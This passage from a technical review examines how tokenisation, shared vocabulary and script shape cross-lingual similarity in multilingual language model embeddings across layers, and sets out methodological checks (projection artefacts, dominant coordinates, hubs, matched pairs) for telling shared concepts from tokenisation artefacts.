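| Half of each embedding shared, 360M | 82.7% |
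| Separate tokens with identical starting vectors, 360M | 78.6% |

Negative scores this small are noise around zero. The two languages differed only in their token IDs, yet the models shared no measurable knowledge between them. The two sets of embeddings had much the same internal structure, and a linear map could largely align them, but a token's embedding was not close to that of its copy.

A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6), while in the copy "dog" is at (0, 1) and "cat" at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0.8 in both languages, because the second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees. But "dog" has a cosine of 0 with its own copy, while "cat" has a cosine of 0.6 with the copy of "dog". Similar patterns of use are enough to give two languages the same arrangement, but something else has to align them.

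The random duplicates that Schäfer and colleagues created did line up, but both copies of a token appeared among the same mixture of other tokens. In the experiment by Gaber and colleagues, the copy of "dog" appeared only among other copies. This suggests that two tokens come together when they occur with the same embedding rows, and that occurring with equivalent words is not enough in these models.

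Real languages gave similar scores. At 360 million parameters, English and Arabic reached 0.9%, and English and Russian reached 1.9%. Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent before training, using spelled-out Arabic for words not in the dictionary. The score rose to at most 12.6%, so merging the tokens helped, but most of the barrier remained. Word order, idioms and dictionary errors could all contribute to it, since word-by-word replacement leaves them in place.

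### Cognates and false friends

In the Kallini experiment, sharing affected thousands of tokens at once. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, changed the rows of hand-checked words. Their list has 2,806 "friends", which are cognates and loanwords, such as "winter", with the same form and meaning in Dutch and English. It also has 511 false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. They trained four models the size of GPT-2 small on 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. The models shared rows for all identical words, for friends only, for false friends only, or for neither. Names and punctuation always had shared rows.

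One study compared each word's contextual vectors in Dutch and English sentences. The vectors were more similar when the two languages shared one embedding row for the word, whether or not it meant the same thing in both. The result was much the same in layer 5 as in the last layer.

They also measured surprisal, −log₂ *p*(word | context), which is low when the model assigns the word a high probability. Each test sentence had two versions, one with the shared word and one with a control word that exists in only one of the languages. For example, a Dutch sentence had "brand" (fire) in one version and "kogel" (bullet) in the other. Both friends and false friends were more predictable than their controls only in models that gave them a single embedding row.

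So the mismatch in meaning did not make "brand" harder to predict in Dutch. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to frequency, since text in both languages trains a shared row. When they controlled for the false friends' frequency in English as well as in Dutch, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the control words never occur in English, so English frequency and being a false friend are almost the same variable, and 32 pairs of sentences are too few to separate them well.

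Human bilinguals read cognates faster than other words, while studies of false friends find slower reading or no difference. Only the model that shared cognates but not false friends between languages matched this pattern. An ordinary tokeniser can't separate cognates from false friends because it has no information about which strings share a meaning.

### Languages in different scripts

Counting identical tokens can't explain why some languages with different scripts transfer well. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, but Urdu uses a form of Arabic script, so they look very different by this measure. Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, propose measuring how easily tokens can be matched. They tokenise translated sentences and run a statistical alignment program, which uses many sentence pairs to estimate which tokens correspond. "Water" is easy to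 align with its Hindi translation if it regularly corresponds to one Hindi token, and harder if the Hindi word is split into several common fragments.

They compared this score, alignability, with literal overlap in existing multilingual encoders. For languages in different scripts, alignability had a correlation of 0.81 with how well a BPE model matched translated sentences, compared with 0.67 for literal overlap. For languages in the same script, literal overlap had the higher correlation, at 0.70 compared with 0.62. The models may therefore rely on identical tokens when these are available. Among larger text-generating models, alignability was the better overall predictor for Mistral 7B, and literal overlap was better for Aya 23 8B and Llama 3 8B.

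Alignability depends on the languages as well as the tokeniser, because related languages have more words that correspond one to one. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) kept the languages fixed and varied the tokeniser. They trained 39 models of about a billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. Every vocabulary had 64,000 entries, but some tokenisers divided them among 419 languages and others among 20, five or two.

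When the tokeniser had more entries for the second language, sentences matched their translations better in the early and middle layers. In the English–German model, the first layer to match at least 90% of sentences was layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and layer 10 with the two-language one. This supports the prediction that a word needs its own row before it can be close to its translation. Chinese was a partial exception, since its alignment was worse with the two-language tokeniser than with the five-language one.

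Better alignment did not improve transfer between the languages. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model's predictions with those of a model trained on the same amount of the target language alone. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokeniser the model used. Having too few vocabulary entries for Arabic and Chinese therefore does not fully explain the poorer transfer between scripts. Vector alignment and useful transfer need to be measured separately.

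### Vectors for language and script

A model could also bring languages together by storing their differences somewhere other than in the vectors for words. Some early multilingual models added a learned language vector to every token embedding at the input. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LANGSAMP*, add one vector for the language and another for the script at the output instead, just before the model predicts a hidden token:

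*o* = *h* + *E*(language) + *E*(script)

To predict a Ukrainian word, the model no longer has to encode "Ukrainian" and "Cyrillic" in its final vector *h*, because the added vectors supply both. After training, users can discard these vectors and use *h* without specifying the language.

Liu and colleagues continued training XLM-R on text in over 500 languages, with and without the added vectors. With them, the model represented different languages more similarly, and transfer was slightly better. It matched 45.1% of Bible sentences to their translations, compared with 42.9% without the added vectors, and its accuracy in classifying topics was 75.9% rather than 75.0% on one of the two test sets. Languages that the original XLM-R didn't cover gained most.

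The method relieves *h* more clearly than it relieves the token embeddings. The score for token *i*, with output embedding *w*ᵢ, is

*o* · *w*ᵢ = *h* · *w*ᵢ + (*E*(language) + *E*(script)) · *w*ᵢ

The last term favours Ukrainian tokens only if their output embeddings point more in the direction of the added vectors than other tokens' do. The output embeddings therefore still need a component for language or script, and tying would give the input embeddings the same component. Measuring how strongly the embedding matrix separates scripts before and after this training would show whether the separation weakens.

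### Cause and scale

The experiments changed which tokens two languages shared while keeping the text the same, so they establish that this choice affects how similar the languages' vectors become. They also show that a shared row can make two uses of a token look alike even when their meanings differ. Whether similar patterns of use can align languages without anchors depends on the model. Such patterns were nearly enough in Dufter and Schütze's tiny BERT models, provided the languages shared position vectors. In the larger text-generating models of Gaber and colleagues, the two languages' vectors had matching arrangements, but the arrangements did not line up with each other.

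There is less evidence that shared tokens also bring the rest of the vocabulary together. If "Berlin" is an anchor, sharing its row should move the separate rows for "dog" and "Hund" closer together. Neither Kallini and colleagues nor Škrjanec and colleagues report testing this on the embedding matrix. Researchers could test it on the Kallini models by comparing the input rows of dictionary translations with and without token sharing.

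The largest model in which researchers controlled token sharing between languages has 7 billion parameters, and the detailed work on which tokens to share used models of GPT-2's size. Nearly all of these models learned only two languages. A model with a hundred languages also has indirect links between them. Serbian, for example, connects Croatian to Russian, because it shares tokens with Croatian when written in Latin letters and with Russian when written in Cyrillic. The translations found among neighbouring tokens in mT5 could depend on such chains, which a bilingual experiment can't reproduce.

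## Does the grouping at the input persist in later layers?

Each layer of a model changes the token vectors it receives, and these changes can merge groups that are separate in the embedding matrix. In a made-up example, "water" has the embedding (2, 1) and "вода" has (−2, 1), where the first number depends on script and the second on meaning. Their cosine similarity is −0.6. If a layer shrinks the first number to a tenth of its size, the vectors become (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.92.

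Later layers can also separate items grouped at the input. For example, they can use context to distinguish the English and German uses of "die". A model whose embeddings cluster by script may therefore still share concepts across scripts in later layers, and translations with similar input embeddings may not stay close.

### From the embeddings to the top of an encoder

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) compared the two ends of the encoder, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Their model covered 103 languages, and their test set had nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language. They averaged the vectors in each sentence and compared languages using SVCCA, which finds weighted sums of each language's coordinates that rise and fall together across the sentences, then averages the correlations.

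Language families formed the strongest groups even in the embeddings, but script mattered too. Slavic and Turkic languages in Latin script lay on one side of the map and those in Cyrillic on the other. At the top of the encoder, the division by script was weaker and the language families were more tightly grouped. The table lists the five languages nearest to each of Urdu and Yiddish, in order of distance.

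| | In the embeddings | At the top of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto, Hindi, Gujarati | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi |
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai, Hmong, Korean | German, Norwegian, Danish, Portuguese, Macedonian |

Urdu, Sindhi and Pashto use Arabic script in this data, but by the top of the encoder, Urdu's five neighbours were all related languages in other scripts. Yiddish, a Germanic language in Hebrew script, had mostly meaningless neighbours in the embeddings. Kudugunta and colleagues associate this with its small amount of training text.

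Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Latin script were each other's nearest neighbours from the start, and their points coincided in the top layer. However, SVCCA ignores rotations and other linear transformations, so the points can coincide even if the sentences' vectors differ. The model was also trained to translate every language into English, which strongly favours merging the languages in the encoder. Training a model only to continue text does not directly favour this.

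### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for the same merging in four text-generating models, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma 2. They took sentences in eleven languages and used a program to romanise those in non-Latin scripts (rewrite them in Latin letters) without changing the words or their order.

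They then searched each layer for units that respond mainly to one language. Some of these units were neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network. Others were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few items from a large stock. To select units, they measured how often each one was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

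entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the scaled rate for language *k*. Suppose a neuron is active on 70% of Hindi tokens and on 10% of tokens in each of three other languages. Its entropy is 0.94, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all four languages. Verma and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active, then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

They repeated the selection on the romanised text and measured the overlap between the two sets of units by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Native and romanised text usually scored below 0.3, and romanised text scored near zero with English. Two sets of equal size that score 0.3 still share 46% of their members.

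In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then fell, while the overlap for sparse features stayed low throughout. Shuffling the words instead of romanising them left an overlap of about 0.60, so changing the script changed the selection much more than shuffling the words did.

Perhaps the models couldn't read the romanised text. To check, Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English and scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another model's contextual vectors to compare a translation with a reference. A higher score means a closer match.

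| | 1B, native | 1B, romanised | 8B, native | 8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The larger Llama model handled romanised Russian well, yet its overall overlap was still only about 0.25. Verma and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity with romanised text can't explain the separation. That seems right for Russian but doubtful for Japanese, which the model could barely translate in Latin letters. Overlap was also lower in the smaller model, at about 0.11, so it did rise with the ability to handle romanised text.

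When Verma and colleagues took the neurons selected only for native-script Hindi and replaced their activity with its average on English text, the 1B model often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons selected in both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%. Even a model with fully shared concepts needs some mechanism for producing Hindi in Devanagari, so script-specific neurons are to be expected.

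### Serbian in both alphabets

*One Language, Two Scripts* found much more agreement between scripts. It used 30 sets of Serbian sentences, each containing an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all written in both Latin and Cyrillic. It recorded which sparse features were active at the last token of each sentence in five Gemma 3 models. The features active for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Both averages cover all five models and the three or four layers tested in each.

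The results by model size are more informative than the average. In the table, each within-script figure is the mean of the Latin and Cyrillic results.

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
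| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The study reports that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does, but only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a paraphrase in the same script was clearly closer to the original than the same sentence in the other script.

The last two rows measure the effect of script separately from meaning. In the smallest model, unrelated sentences shared more features if they used the same script. In the largest, sharing a script made almost no difference. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts were still more alike than unrelated Serbian and English sentences (0.21 compared with 0.16), so some features seem to respond to Serbian in either alphabet.

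The study also checked for an effect of tokenisation. The two versions of a sentence usually differed by only one or two tokens, and the difference in token count had almost no correlation with feature overlap (0.055). But this correlation tests only whether a difference in length matters, and two spellings with the same number of tokens can still be split differently. If a tokeniser split "voda" into "vo" and "da" but "вода" into "в" and "ода", the counts would match, but the boundaries and the amount of training behind each piece would differ. Different tokens would most likely reduce the overlap, so this gap doesn't undermine the finding that overlap is high. However, it is unknown how much of the remaining difference between the scripts comes from the tokeniser.

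### Why the two results differ

The choice of units could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a sentence activates 80 features, of which 60 depend on its meaning and 20 on its script. Written in the other script, it activates the same 60 and 20 different ones. For the same model, counting every active feature, as the Serbian study did, gives a Jaccard similarity of 60/100, or 0.6, while counting only the script-selective features gives 0/40, or 0.

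Verma and colleagues' selection rule excludes neurons with high entropy, such as one that responds to the concept of water in Hindi, English and Chinese alike. This exclusion partly explains the near-zero overlap between romanised Hindi and English, so the result is weak evidence that the two have no concepts in common.

The rule also depends on the other languages in the comparison. Verma and colleagues ran it separately on native-script and romanised text. A neuron that responds to certain Latin letter pairs may separate English from native-script Hindi and Russian, but not from their romanised versions. Its entropy would then change even if its response to English stayed the same.

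The kind of feature may also matter. Verma and colleagues combined activity over all tokens in a language, including pieces of words, where script has its most direct effect. The Serbian study used only the last token of each sentence, after the model had processed everything before it. The two studies' sparse autoencoders also came from different sources and used different rules for how many features could be active at once.

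The spellings also differ in how familiar they are. Serbs use both alphabets every day, so a model can learn many Serbian words in both forms. Automatic romanisation produces many spellings that people seldom use, such as "rāma" for a Hindi name usually spelled "Ram", so a model has had little chance to connect them with the native forms. Verma and colleagues also tested a version without accents, but "rama" is still unusual.

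Running both measurements on the same Gemma model would show which of these differences matters most. If language-selective neurons for Serbian also had little overlap between scripts, the choice of units would be the main cause. If romanised Hindi still scored much lower than Serbian when every active feature was counted, spelling would matter more.

### Reading the language from each layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) measures how accurately a linear classifier can identify a sentence's language at every layer of six models. The training data had 5,000 sentences in each of five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese), so guessing would score 20%. Average accuracy was between 18% and 20% at layer 0, the embedding layer, and between 93% and 99.8% after the first transformer layer.

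This seems to contradict the results for XLM-R, where a linear classifier can separate the input vectors by script almost perfectly. The results probably differ because Kim and Lee represented each sentence by the vector of its last token. At layer 0, that vector is only the token's embedding and contains no information about the rest of the sentence. If every sentence ends with the same token, the probe receives the same vector every time and can't do better than chance.

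The scores fit this explanation. For one model, OpenMath2-8B, they were 20% for English, 0% for Spanish and Chinese, and 40% each for French and German. Five training runs would give exactly these scores if each run assigned every sentence to a single language: English in one run, French in two and German in two. The shared token is unlikely to be a full stop, because Chinese has its own full stop, which would have made Chinese easy to recognise. An end-of-text or padding marker would fit better.

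The jump after layer 0 therefore shows how quickly attention copies information about the language to the last position, not that the embedding matrix lacks this information. A fairer test at layer 0 would average the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence, and would probably identify the language easily from words such as "the" and "und".

Kim and Lee also assigned each token to the language whose probe direction had the highest cosine similarity with the token's output embedding. In models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, 16.4% of the tokens assigned to Chinese were actually Chinese, compared with 3.9% in models trained mainly on English. They interpret the difference as an imprint of the training text on the models' geometry. But the two groups consist of Qwen and Llama models, and Chelombitko and colleagues found that Chinese characters make up 16.7% of the Qwen vocabulary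 and 2.8% of Llama 3's. Assigning tokens at random would give nearly the same percentages, so the comparison is little evidence of an imprint beyond the vocabulary.

High accuracy in classifying languages, as with scripts, is weak evidence of how far apart they are. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that the vectors for different languages became less similar with depth and were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. Most language-selective neurons were in layers 24 to 28. The paper's probes passed 99% accuracy only from layer 14 onwards, whereas Kim and Lee reported 99.8% at layer 1 of the base model. The layer at which probes can identify a language evidently depends on the test, including which languages it covers.

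### What the tokeniser leaves behind

In von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models, the representations of a sentence and its translation became more similar through most of the network, then less similar in the final layer. This is consistent with a model that brings the languages together in its middle layers and separates them again to produce words in one language.

Giving the second language more vocabulary entries improved the match between translations in the early and middle layers, and also made facts readable in earlier layers. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with the "logit lens", which scores a middle layer's vector against the output embeddings as if it came from the last layer. Given a translation of "The capital of France is", it shows the layer where the answer begins to appear. The researchers suggest that earlier access to facts could explain the improved match.

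A language whose tokens are isolated at the input can also remain distinct in later layers. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured the average cosine between random tokens of the same language at each layer, for 30 languages in nine models. Languages with less text generally had more similar token vectors. Amharic was an exception, and its profile across the layers differed from those of languages with similar amounts of text. It was the only one of the 30 in a non-Latin script and shared no tokens with the others. Meyer and Buys attribute the difference to its script and conclude that its vectors remain distinct at every layer.

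However, the cosine similarity between Amharic tokens measures how tightly they cluster with each other, not how far they are from their English translations, so Amharic could have an unusual geometry and still share concepts with English. With only one such language, the effect of the script also can't be separated from anything else peculiar to Amharic.

### The same English with and without a second language

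In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same design and tokeniser, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. To compare two models, they found the rotation that best matched one model's vectors for 3,000 common English words to the other's, then tested 1,000 different English concepts.

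The main test measured each concept's position on 50 contrasts, such as red and white. The position on that contrast is the inner product of the concept's vector with the direction from "red" to "white". "Wedding dress" might be nearer to red in a bilingual model than in an English-only model. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the differences in position between the two models, then subtracted the average difference between English-only models that started from different random values. A result near zero means that the second language made no more difference than a new random start.

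| Difference beyond random variation | Token embeddings | Contextual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the contrasts | 0.014 | 0.386 |
| Cosines between concepts | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 25 nearest neighbours | 0.029 | 0.015 |

The English embeddings were nearly as similar as those of two English-only models by the main measure, but the contextual vectors differed much more. On average, this difference was largest in the middle layers. It was already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 training steps, and a more flexible alignment did not remove it.

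The other measures show a less clear contrast between the input and later layers. The nearest neighbours differed slightly more in the embeddings than in the contextual vectors, though both values are small, about the size of their variation between comparisons. Inner products grow with vector length, so 0.014 and 0.386 are not directly comparable if contextual vectors are longer. When Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, the middle layers still differed most.

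Part of the average difference of 0.386 also reflects how much English the models were trained on. In half of the comparisons, the bilingual model was trained on half as much English as the model it was compared with, and those comparisons had a median difference of 0.53. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median was 0.16, or 0.18 if the English documents were different. The second language therefore seems to have its own effect, but a smaller one than the average suggests.

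Two models with similar English embeddings may thus relate English concepts differently in later layers. The experiment did not measure whether English words and their translations move closer together, and eight languages are too few to test whether script influences the change. Each bilingual model came from a single training run, so the figures for individual languages are uncertain.

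## How can one tell a shared concept from a tokenisation artefact?

Researchers usually find clusters of tokens using two-dimensional maps, cosine similarities or lists of nearest neighbours. All three can show groups that the vectors barely support, so researchers need to check for this before asking whether a group reflects meaning.

### What a map leaves out

Most maps of embeddings come from UMAP or from an older method, t-SNE, which converts distances into neighbour probabilities. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* picks *j* as a neighbour is

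exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers all the other points and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of *i* extends. The method then arranges the points on the page to give them similar probabilities there.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every squared distance does not change the map, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The made-up example below adds 1,000 and measures separation by the silhouette score, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is a point's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group.

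| | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 added to squared distances | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has an "impostor", a second set of points that has almost no separation but produces the same t-SNE map. They built one from real data on 2,638 cells. The impostor keeps each point's neighbours in the same order of distance, so a map can be evidence of which tokens are nearest to one another, but not of how much nearer they are.

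Token embeddings may be especially prone to this exaggeration. The traces of their random starting values add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, because so many small differences average out. That amount has little effect on t-SNE, so a weak difference between scripts could look like a wide gap.

A map can also hide real groups. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional groups, the groups disappeared from the map.

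Their proofs concern t-SNE, but UMAP has similar faults. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots may not match the original space, and *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) adds that both methods can create spurious clusters. UMAP also depends on random choices. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), runs with identical settings produced different plots, some with visual artefacts.

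If a researcher colours the tokens in a projection by script, readers look for script groups and easily overlook a division by frequency or leading space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists often use such projections to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to bias. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing the same projection several times, coloured by script, frequency, token length and leading space. If frequency explains the clusters as well as script does, the projection alone can't show which is responsible.

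### When a few coordinates or tokens dominate

Cosine similarity uses the full vectors, but one large coordinate can dominate it. The made-up vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, which drops to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) removed the coordinate that contributed most to the average cosine in each of four English models, then measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain.

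| | Embedding layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| BERT | 99.9% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 56.6% |
| XLNet | 99.9% | 2.8% |

The problem was severe in later layers but almost absent from the embedding layer, except in RoBERTa. XLM-R uses RoBERTa's design, so its multilingual embedding matrix may have the same fault, but this would need to be checked.

Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly every layer. But standardising gives every coordinate the same weight, so it could shrink a script difference that the model stores in one large coordinate. It is safer to report the cosines both with and without standardisation.

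A coordinate's effect on cosine is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), however, found that the extreme last-layer coordinates of newer models serve to favour frequent tokens. A large coordinate can therefore affect a model's predictions while carrying little information about meaning.

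Neighbour lists have a different weakness, which is that in high-dimensional spaces a few points, called hubs, can be among the nearest neighbours of a huge number of others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in the output matrices of five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They listed each token's ten nearest neighbours and counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of these lists, compared with an average of ten.

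| | Hubs by straight-line distance | Lists containing the largest | Hubs by cosine | Lists containing the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama 3 | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

One token was a neighbour of more than half of Llama 3's vocabulary when neighbours were measured by straight-line distance. Using cosine similarity instead reduced this problem, but eliminated it only in OLMo.

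Most hubs are what Nielsen and colleagues call "junk" tokens, such as line breaks followed by long runs of spaces. But Mistral's top five by straight-line distance include the Russian words for "of October", "of February" and "of September", and Llama 3's top five by cosine include the Cyrillic word ending "ючись". A Cyrillic hub adds a second script to thousands of Latin neighbour lists, so it could raise the number of scripts per list even if the tokens share no meaning. That number is the figure that distinguished mT5 from XLM-R. Nielsen and colleagues expect hubs in input matrices too but did not test this.

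These hubs showed no clear relation to token frequency, so comparing tokens of equal frequency won't remove them. One of the remedies that Nielsen and colleagues list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, corrects each cosine for how close the two tokens are to everything else:

adjusted similarity = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r* is a token's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose "dog" has a cosine of 0.40 with its Russian translation, "собака", and 0.45 with a hub. If *r* is 0.35 for "dog", 0.30 for "собака" and 0.44 for the hub, the adjusted scores are 0.15 for "собака" and 0.11 for the hub, so the translation now ranks first.

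### Chinese radicals in two dots

*Geometric Patterns of Meaning* (Gong, 2026) is a good case for these checks. It maps words, characters and parts of characters with PHATE, a method that follows short steps between neighbouring points to preserve both small groups and longer paths. The study uses the output vectors of complete embedding models, not rows of an embedding matrix.

Gong mapped Chinese radicals, the components of characters, with a multilingual Sentence-BERT model, and the radicals without independent meaning collapsed into two dots. Gong concludes that the model fails to distinguish structural parts from meaningful ones. But Gong does not report the radicals' token counts or frequencies, and either could explain the collapse.

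Purely structural radicals are rare as separate characters. Ordinary text contains 河 ("river"), for example, but almost never its left-hand part 氵 on its own. The tokeniser handles 河 as a character with its own code, so text about rivers does not train the vector for 氵. The meaningful characters in an earlier dataset, described in *Geometric Structures and Patterns of Meaning* (Gong, 2025), include 人 ("person"), 口 ("mouth") and 月 ("moon"), which are all common words, so the two groups differ in frequency as well as meaning.

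Tokenisation could produce the dots even more directly. If the tokeniser has no entry for a radical and can't split it into bytes, it replaces the radical with its "unknown" token. The model then receives the same input for all such radicals, so it must give them the same output. A byte-level tokeniser would keep them distinct, but their byte sequences could still be very similar. In one Unicode block for radicals, every character begins with the byte E2, followed by BA or BB.

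Printing the token numbers for each radical would test the "unknown" explanation. If the numbers differ, the next step is to add obsolete characters that have a dictionary meaning but are as rare as the radicals and split into as many tokens. If those characters collapse too, rarity or splitting is the likelier cause. If they stay apart, Gong's explanation becomes more plausible. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (Gong, 2026) filters out duplicates before drawing its maps, which would remove identical vectors but not nearly identical ones.

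When Gong removed the structural radicals, the arrangement of the meaningful characters also changed from a flat plane to three dimensions. A group's position on such a map evidently depends on what else is plotted.

Gong's choice of method and model is also a concern. The study compared 12 mapping methods and selected PHATE for its balance of clusters and branches, then reported clusters and branches as universal patterns. It chose its main model, Qwen3-0.6B, partly because that model separated scripts well, so the map is not independent evidence that embeddings separate scripts.

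PHATE may also suit token embeddings poorly. It belongs to a family of methods that assume the data lie near a smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested this assumption on the neighbourhoods of individual tokens in four language models and found violations in all four models.

### A space can reverse a ranking

Even a test without maps can accidentally measure the tokeniser. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gave single English words to seven embedding models and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings. The table shows four of the models' correlations on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs rated for similarity.

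| | Word alone | Space before | Space after | "meaning:" before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.486 | 0.564 | 0.628 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.495 | 0.419 | 0.530 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.641 |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores nearly twice as high as Qwen3-Embedding-8B without a leading space, but slightly lower with one. BGE's scores don't change because, as Ranjan suggests, its tokeniser discards the extra space, while the other three models' tokenisers include it in the token.

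OpenAI's score is higher for "meaning: dog", where the word also follows a space, than for the word alone, so its spaced entries don't necessarily have worse vectors. Qwen's score also rises with a space after the word, which normally leaves the word's own token unchanged. The models probably respond to unusual short inputs as well as to the choice of entry. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it measures the outputs of whole models.

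Researchers comparing languages should decide in advance whether to test words with or without a leading space, then repeat the test with the other form. Otherwise, an apparent difference between English and Chinese could come from leading spaces, which English words usually have and Chinese words usually lack.

### Choosing comparable pairs

A test for shared meaning should begin with one vocabulary entry per word. If "dog", "␣dog" and "Dog" all remain, one concept counts three times, and the variants fill neighbour lists that might otherwise contain translations. Removing the duplicates prevents groups made up only of typographic variants, but it doesn't explain why the remaining words cluster. The test must also exclude strings that use the same embedding row in both languages, because their cosine similarity is always 1.

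One should divide the remaining translation pairs by origin into names, loanwords and cognates, and words with unrelated forms. "Berlin" and "Берлин" occur in texts about the same city, and "computer" and "компьютер" in texts about the same technology, so the words in each pair have unusually similar uses. Words with unrelated forms, such as "dog" and "собака", are a harder test. "Water" and "вода" look unrelated but descend from the same ancient word, so dividing the pairs correctly requires a good etymological dictionary.

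Each translation pair then needs a matched pair that isn't a translation. For "dog" and "собака", the matched pair could be "dog" and "погода" ("weather"), which has the same script and number of letters as "собака", provided that each word is a single token and the two Russian words are about equally frequent. Frequency matters because common tokens can lie close together whatever they mean. If the training text isn't public, the order in which BPE created the entries gives a rough frequency ranking.

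Suppose translations have an average cosine of 0.30 and random pairs 0.05. Suppose also that non-translations matched to the translations for script, frequency and length average 0.22. Those three factors then account for 0.17 of the 0.25 difference between translations and random pairs. Only 0.08 remains for meaning, so the full difference overstates the evidence for shared concepts. The table divides these invented results by origin.

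| Invented English–Russian data | Pairs | Translations | Matched pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Loanwords and cognates | 90 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated forms | 150 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| All | 300 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

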